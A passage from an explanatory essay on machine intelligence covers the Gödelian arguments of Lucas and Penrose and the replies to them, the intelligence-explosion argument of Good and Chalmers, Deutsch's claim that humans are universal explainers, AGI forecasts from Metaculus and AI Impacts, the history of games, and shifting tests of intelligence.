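3. If F could prove G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G. So if F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, it cannot prove G.
4. That is what G claims, so G is true.
5. A person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, but the machine cannot prove it.
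6. The machine therefore does not match the person after all. The same reasoning applies to any other machine, so no machine is equal to a human mind.

In 1950 Turing had already replied that human minds might have such limits too. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, so he saw no reason for them to be very pleased when a machine fails. A person who finds G has outdone only one machine. Adding G to F as a new axiom produces a stronger system that can prove G but has an unprovable sentence of its own. There might always be a cleverer machine whose sentence the person could not find.

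The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave another reply in 1960. The reasoning above shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that conditional too. To know that G is true, a person also has to know that F is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If F captured everything a human mathematician could ever prove, it would be so complicated that the mathematician might have no way of knowing whether it contained a contradiction. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years on a system for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902.

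Lucas and Penrose respond that people make mistakes but can recognise and correct them, so their underlying standards are consistent. This is a reasonable hope, but it is unproven, and a machine could also correct its mistakes. Unless the person can know that F is consistent, they have no demonstrated advantage over the machine, and the argument does not show that human minds surpass all machines.

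Claude's proof did not refute Lucas and Penrose, however, because they never denied that a machine could prove very hard theorems. Lean works from fixed axioms and rules, and the Riemann hypothesis turned out to follow from them. Lucas and Penrose's objection is about a sentence that does not follow from those axioms and rules. If Lean's system is consistent, there is such a sentence, no matter how many famous conjectures a computer proves in it.

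The proof makes the argument matter less in practice, because a machine can evidently go further in mathematics than people have without ever proving its own G. Human mathematicians also rely on assumptions they cannot prove. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof came with a guarantee that they would never accept a false proof, but the guarantee assumes set theory, which mathematicians trust without being able to prove its consistency from its own axioms.

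### From human-level AI to an intelligence explosion

Removing one supposed limit does not show that machines will go far beyond us. Turing suggested how they might in the same 1950 article, using a comparison to a nuclear pile. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that soon dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought that most human minds were "sub-critical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a few were super-critical, so that one idea may lead to a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made super-critical.

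If each idea leads on average to half of another, one idea produces two in total, counting itself. If each leads to nine-tenths of another, the total is ten. If each leads to one or more, the expected total has no limit. Alpöge's account of his work with Claude sounds like a large response to a single idea from outside. But a pile just below the critical size can also produce a large response before it stops, so one such response does not show that Claude is super-critical.

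I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Turing on breaking German codes, applied a similar idea to the design of machines in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and these could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

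The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument more carefully in 2010:

1. There will be AI at the human level.
2. If there is AI at the human level, there will soon be AI that is more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI that is more intelligent than any human, there will soon be AI that is far more intelligent, exceeding the cleverest person by as much as a person exceeds a mouse.
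4. Therefore there will be AI far more intelligent than any human.

Each premise allows for exceptions, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines. Chalmers supported the second premise by arguing that people will probably create human-level AI by a method they can extend, such as by improving the program or adding computing power. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but people can't extend that method in these ways.

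The third premise is the most doubtful, because it requires the process to continue for many generations of machines. Chalmers thought it would if a system that was 10% more intelligent was also at least 10% better at designing intelligent systems. But the easiest improvements may come first. Suppose that the first generation gains 10 points on some scale:

| Size of each gain | First three gains | Total after ten generations |
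|---|---|---|
| Half of the one before | 10, 5, 2.5 | Just under 20 |
| Same as the one before | 10, 10, 10 | 100 |
| 20% larger than the one before | 10, 12, 14.4 | About 260 |

In the first row, the machines improve themselves forever but never gain more than 20 points in total. Chalmers's conclusion requires growth closer to that in the other two rows. The table treats intelligence as a single quantity, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel's idea of strange intelligence puts in doubt, but Chalmers's argument requires only that some ability improves itself and that other important abilities improve with it.

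### Whether AI is speeding up its own improvement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the Riemann proof makes an intelligence explosion more likely. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including improving AI's ability to build AI.

Some of the evidence from 2026 supports him. AI research involves a lot of programming, and Anthropic's account of Fable 5.2's prototype operating system suggests that models can now do much of it. Claude also helped Sernau's team shorten the Riemann proof by more than 99% within five days of its release. But shortening the proof did not make Claude more intelligent. Improvement can sustain itself only if a model helps make a better model, which then contributes at least as much to the next one.

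AI research is also harder to test than a proof. The communities that checked Alpöge's 17 million lines needed about a day. To find out whether a new design produces a better model, researchers may have to train one, which can take weeks or months and many chips. Even then they may disagree about the result, as they did over Astra's two scores on the same games. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for training, an AI that did everything else instantly would only double the project's speed, unless it also sped up the training.

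In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which its Gemini models wrote and tested programs, had made one part of Gemini's training 23% faster, which reduced the total training time by 1%. This is a small example of an AI improving the process that produces its successors, as Good imagined. But a saving of 1% gives the next model very little help in finding another, so on its own it would not start a chain of further improvements.

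Researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth pursuing. In the August attempt, Claude worked almost without guidance and did not find the approach that succeeded in November, when Alpöge set the direction. Fable 5.2 likewise designed a clever study for Mollick but could not tell what to leave out. In both cases AI sped up parts of the research, but people supplied much of the judgement, so the process was not self-sustaining. Better evidence for Chalmers's premise would be a series of models that each made a comparable advance in less time than the one before, without more staff or chips.

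### Deutsch's claim that humans are already universal

The physicist David Deutsch denies that machines could surpass us in the way Chalmers's mouse comparison suggests. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. His argument starts from Turing's universal machine. A person with enough time, paper and patience can carry out any computation that a computer can. People can also create new explanations, and Deutsch sees no limit to this ability. In his view, claiming that part of the world is beyond human explanation is much like claiming that it works by magic.

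If Deutsch is right, a machine could think faster than we do and remember more, but it could not understand anything that we could not. He adds that people could use computers to make up for their lack of speed and memory. On his view, of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, speed and collective would be possible but quality would not, at least if it means understanding things permanently beyond us.

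Many philosophers and scientists think that human minds are also limited in the kinds of things they can understand. In 1989 Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand it. Monkeys, for example, cannot grasp what an electron is. He thought that humans might be unable, in the same way, to understand how brains produce consciousness. The linguist Noam Chomsky has pointed out that a rat can learn many mazes but not one in which it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction. It would be surprising if evolution had given such limits to rats and monkeys but not to humans.

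Deutsch can answer that rats and monkeys are not universal explainers, so their limits are not evidence that we have limits. We can use language and writing to describe concepts our ancestors never needed, such as electrons. This explains why people understand so much more than other animals, but it does not show that people can understand everything. Carrying out a computation is also not the same as understanding it, as Searle argued with the Chinese room.

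The Riemann proof illustrates the difference. At ten seconds a line, a mathematician would need about 47,000 hours, or nearly 24 years of full-time work, to read the original 17 million lines. The 76,000-line version would take about five weeks. That fits Deutsch's view, because the proof's length was most of what had seemed to put it beyond any reader. But someone who had checked every line might still not know why the primes behave as they do. If mathematicians come to understand the argument over the next few years, Deutsch will have a good example. If they do not, he and McGinn could still disagree about whether more time would help.

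## Forecasts of human-level AI: how the chosen threshold sets the date

Chalmers's argument starts from human-level AI but includes no date for its arrival. People who give dates differ by decades, partly because they are forecasting different events, so two distant forecasts could both be right. In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, put the first "weakly general" AI system at 3 September 2027. The latest survey by the research group AI Impacts gave even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

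### What each forecast requires

To count as weakly general on Metaculus, one system has to do four things:

- pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what the pronouns in ambiguous sentences refer to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
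- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be able to explain its answers or describe its progress in the game, so four unconnected programs cannot meet the criteria. For much the same reason, Rapaport wanted a mind's abilities to be connected.

A harder Metaculus question concerns the first "general AI system". According to *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a prediction market that copies the question, the system must first pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send pictures and sound as well as text, and judges deliberately ask difficult questions. The system must also average 90% on exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems at its first attempt. Finally, it must assemble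 a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions written for people. Because of the minimum in each subject, a high score in physics can't make up for a poor one in law, as it could in the plain averages that Fourati criticised.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a different standard in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), where AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks about the "full automation of labor", which applies the same standard to every occupation.

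| Forecast | Breadth required | Depth required | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus, October 2026) | Conversation, ambiguous sentences, school mathematics, one video game | Mostly that of an able school student | September 2027 |
| General AI system (Metaculus, October 2026) | Longer conversation, 57 academic subjects, programming, building a model car | High exam marks and competent assembly | November 2030 |
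| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts, surveyed December 2024) | Every task, physical ones included | Better and cheaper than human workers | 2042 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026) | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Full automation of labor (AI Impacts, surveyed December 2024) | Every occupation | Better and cheaper than human workers | 2098 |

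The word "every" makes a large difference to the forecast date. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and a machine has a 99% chance of being able to do each one by some year. If the chances are independent, it has only a 37% chance of being able to do all 100. Progress on different tasks tends to go together, so the true figure would be higher, but the date for "every task" still depends on whichever task machines become able to do last.

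A harder threshold does not always get a later date, however. High-level machine intelligence includes plumbing and surgery, which the Institute's definition leaves out, yet it is forecast eight years earlier. The forecasts came from different groups, and the Institute's median date of 2050 assumes that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, and would not reach 50% until later.

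Different thresholds therefore explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often expect AGI at very different times.

Under a looser definition, some researchers think human-level AI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that can do "a wide range" of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed and another 24.3% expected one within two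 years. The sample is small, and a researcher can think AGI exists under this definition without thinking that machines can do every job.

A forecast can also be about when machines will be able to do the work or when they will actually be doing it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. It gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing at least half of those jobs within ten years of that point, because companies have to adopt the systems and regulators may delay them.

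### When the date depends on the test

Changes in the Metaculus forecasts suggest that forecasters also consider how someone would check the result. In August 2025, the median date for weakly general AI was April 2027. By June 2026 it had moved later, to June 2028, and by July to August 2028, although models had improved a great deal. Yet the median for the harder system moved slightly earlier, from June 2033 in October 2025 to October 2032 in July 2026.

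Machines are unlikely to have moved further from mastering school mathematics while getting closer to passing a two-hour interrogation and assembling a model Ferrari. Forecasters may instead have doubted that anyone would run the easier tests exactly as written. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT papers, so it could fail to qualify however good its mathematics was.

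By 26 October 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, both medians were much earlier. A quarter of the probability for weakly general AI was on dates before 23 September, which had already passed. Either some forecasters thought a qualifying system already existed, or they had not updated their predictions.

### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts' two questions should have had similar answers. If machines can do every task in a surgeon's working day better and more cheaply than a surgeon, little of the job is left to automate. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, and it might come earlier, since it doesn't require machines to be good at tasks that nobody does for a living.

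Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found the reverse. Their 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The same thing happened in all four rounds:

| Year of survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
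| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some participants received the question about tasks and others the one about occupations, so the gap does not mean that any individual gave contradictory answers. But both groups were AI researchers from the same conferences, which makes it unlikely that one group was far more sceptical by chance.

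Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Participants answered the question about occupations after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after naming an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general.

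"Task" and "occupation" may also suggest different amounts of breadth. "Task" brings to mind something short and separate, such as translating a letter. An occupation involves deciding which tasks need doing, fitting them together and dealing with whatever goes wrong. Those are strictly tasks too, but a busy respondent could easily leave them out.

Some participants may also have been thinking about adoption, although AI Impacts told them to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe full automation as requiring economic deployment. Language models wrote most of the first draft of their report, but the human researchers who checked it didn't correct the mistake, so it is evidently easy to make.

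The method of combining answers may widen the gap. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers to show how their probability rises over time, then averages the curves. Suppose 40% of respondents think full automation is centuries away and give it almost no chance of happening by 2100. The average can reach 50% by then only if the other 60% are, on average, about 83% sure it will happen (0.5 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.83). The headline year can therefore be much later than the one a typical optimist would give. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both fitting and combining the curves involve judgement.

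A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked half of the participants how likely a milestone was by certain years, and asked the other half when it would reach certain probabilities. For the same event, high-level machine intelligence, the first group put the date for a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away.

These results suggest that many researchers have no settled date and work one out when asked. A change of wording can move an answer by 17 years, so the difference between 2042 and 2050 means little. Comparing answers to the same question over time is more informative. Since 2022, the dates for both tasks and occupations have moved earlier in each round, so researchers seem to expect human-level AI sooner than they did.

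The survey also asked about specific tasks, which makes it possible to check some of the researchers' forecasts. In 2023 they thought that 33 of 39 tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The other six included solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and installing the wiring in a house. Three years later, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, with guidance from Alpöge. Although Claude did not do it alone, the researchers seem to have been too cautious about mathematics. They may have been right about the wiring, since robots controlled by Fable 5.2 had only progressed to handling puzzle cubes and bottle caps.

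The respondents may also not be the people best placed to know. The latest round had a response rate of about 10%, and Portfolio reports that it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find participants. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, before GPT-5 was released.

Metaculus has a similar inconsistency. Its forecasters expect the first weakly general AI in September 2027 and the first superintelligent AI about 28 months later. That puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before their date for the first general AI system, even though Metaculus requires a superintelligence to match the best humans at any task, which would presumably include building model cars. Medians for separate questions do not have to add up exactly, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question,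 but the forecasts are still too imprecise to support a timetable.

### How machines crossed the human range in games

Games provide a record of machines passing the human level, which forecasts of general AI lack. AI Impacts estimates that programs took nearly 40 years to progress from human beginner to champion level in draughts, nearly 50 in chess and more than 30 in Go. These figures are approximate because they depend on who counts as a beginner and which victory counts as decisive.

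Garry Kasparov beat IBM's chess computer Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. An improved version won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them using rules that its engineers had refined with the help of grandmasters.

Programs did not stop improving when they reached the champion's standard. Chess players have ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result:

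expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the stronger player's lead in rating points, and a draw counts as half a point. The best programs are now rated at least 700 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, which gives them an expected score of about 98% against him. The comparison is rough because their ratings come mostly from games against other programs, but they would clearly beat him.

In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, five months later. In 2017 a successor won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. DeepMind's AlphaZero then learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. After about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it was stronger than Stockfish, then the leading chess program.

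Programs improved past the human level in all of these games. The best human standard depends on our brains and on how long we have studied a game, so it need not limit a program that searches or practises in its own way. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a machine that learns by copying people could progress more slowly near the top of the human range, because there are fewer examples to learn from. The first AlphaGo began with human games, but AlphaZero did without them because it could find out for itself which moves won.

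That is also why games are an unreliable guide to most other work. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, and the rules settled the result of each one immediately. Mathematics is similar because Lean can check a proof. But nobody can practise a teacher's or a manager's decisions tens of millions of times, and the person who makes one may wait years to find out whether it was right, or may never be sure.

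Even among games, success in one was a poor guide to when machines would succeed in another. Nineteen years passed between Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov at chess and AlphaGo's over Lee at Go, although both games have two players, fixed rules and no hidden information. Deep Blue's method did not work for Go, which has many more possible moves and whose positions are much harder to judge by simple rules. If machines reached human level across occupations as unevenly as they did across board games, the gap between the first occupation and the last could be very long.

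AlphaZero gives some reason to expect shorter gaps. It mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi within days using the same learning method, though it trained a separate network for each. Once a method is general enough, machines may pass the human level in many areas at about the same time. Forecasters therefore need to know how widely current methods apply, which they can't learn from the speed of progress in any one game.

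### When a test stops counting

People have often stopped regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine could do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this pattern, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines have not done yet. A forecast of human-level AI cannot come true if the threshold moves whenever a machine approaches it.

In 1979, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, he said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought."

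Hofstadter had good reason to change his mind about the test, because Deep Blue played chess superbly and could do nothing else. But his remark goes further than the evidence, since a person may still have to think to play chess even if a machine can win without thinking.

Someone who changes a standard to avoid a conclusion usually can't explain what was wrong with the old one, except that a machine met it. A fair correction identifies a fault that would matter whoever took the test. For example, seeing the exam paper beforehand would invalidate a student's mark as well as a machine's. A correction is also more credible if critics pointed out the fault before any machine succeeded. Block's objection to judging intelligence by conversation dates from 1981, more than 40 years before language models did well in Turing tests, so it can't have been an excuse for dismissing them.

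People can also lower a standard to reach a conclusion they want. Marcus and his co-authors accused Chen and colleagues of doing this with "AGI". If someone announces that AGI has arrived without defining it, no one can tell whether the standard has moved. Both sides can avoid this problem by writing down their criteria beforehand.

Metaculus renamed its question about weakly general AI, which was earlier titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* It added its harder question before ChatGPT came out, so it was not reacting to chatbots that had done too well. Because both questions remain open, a machine can get credit for meeting the easier criteria even if nobody calls the result AGI any more.

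The harder criteria may also come to look inadequate. If a machine meets all of them in 2030, critics could fairly object that answering exam questions and assembling a model Ferrari leave out most of what people do at work, because that is already clear. They would have less justification for claiming that following assembly instructions never required intelligence if they decided this only after a machine had built the car.
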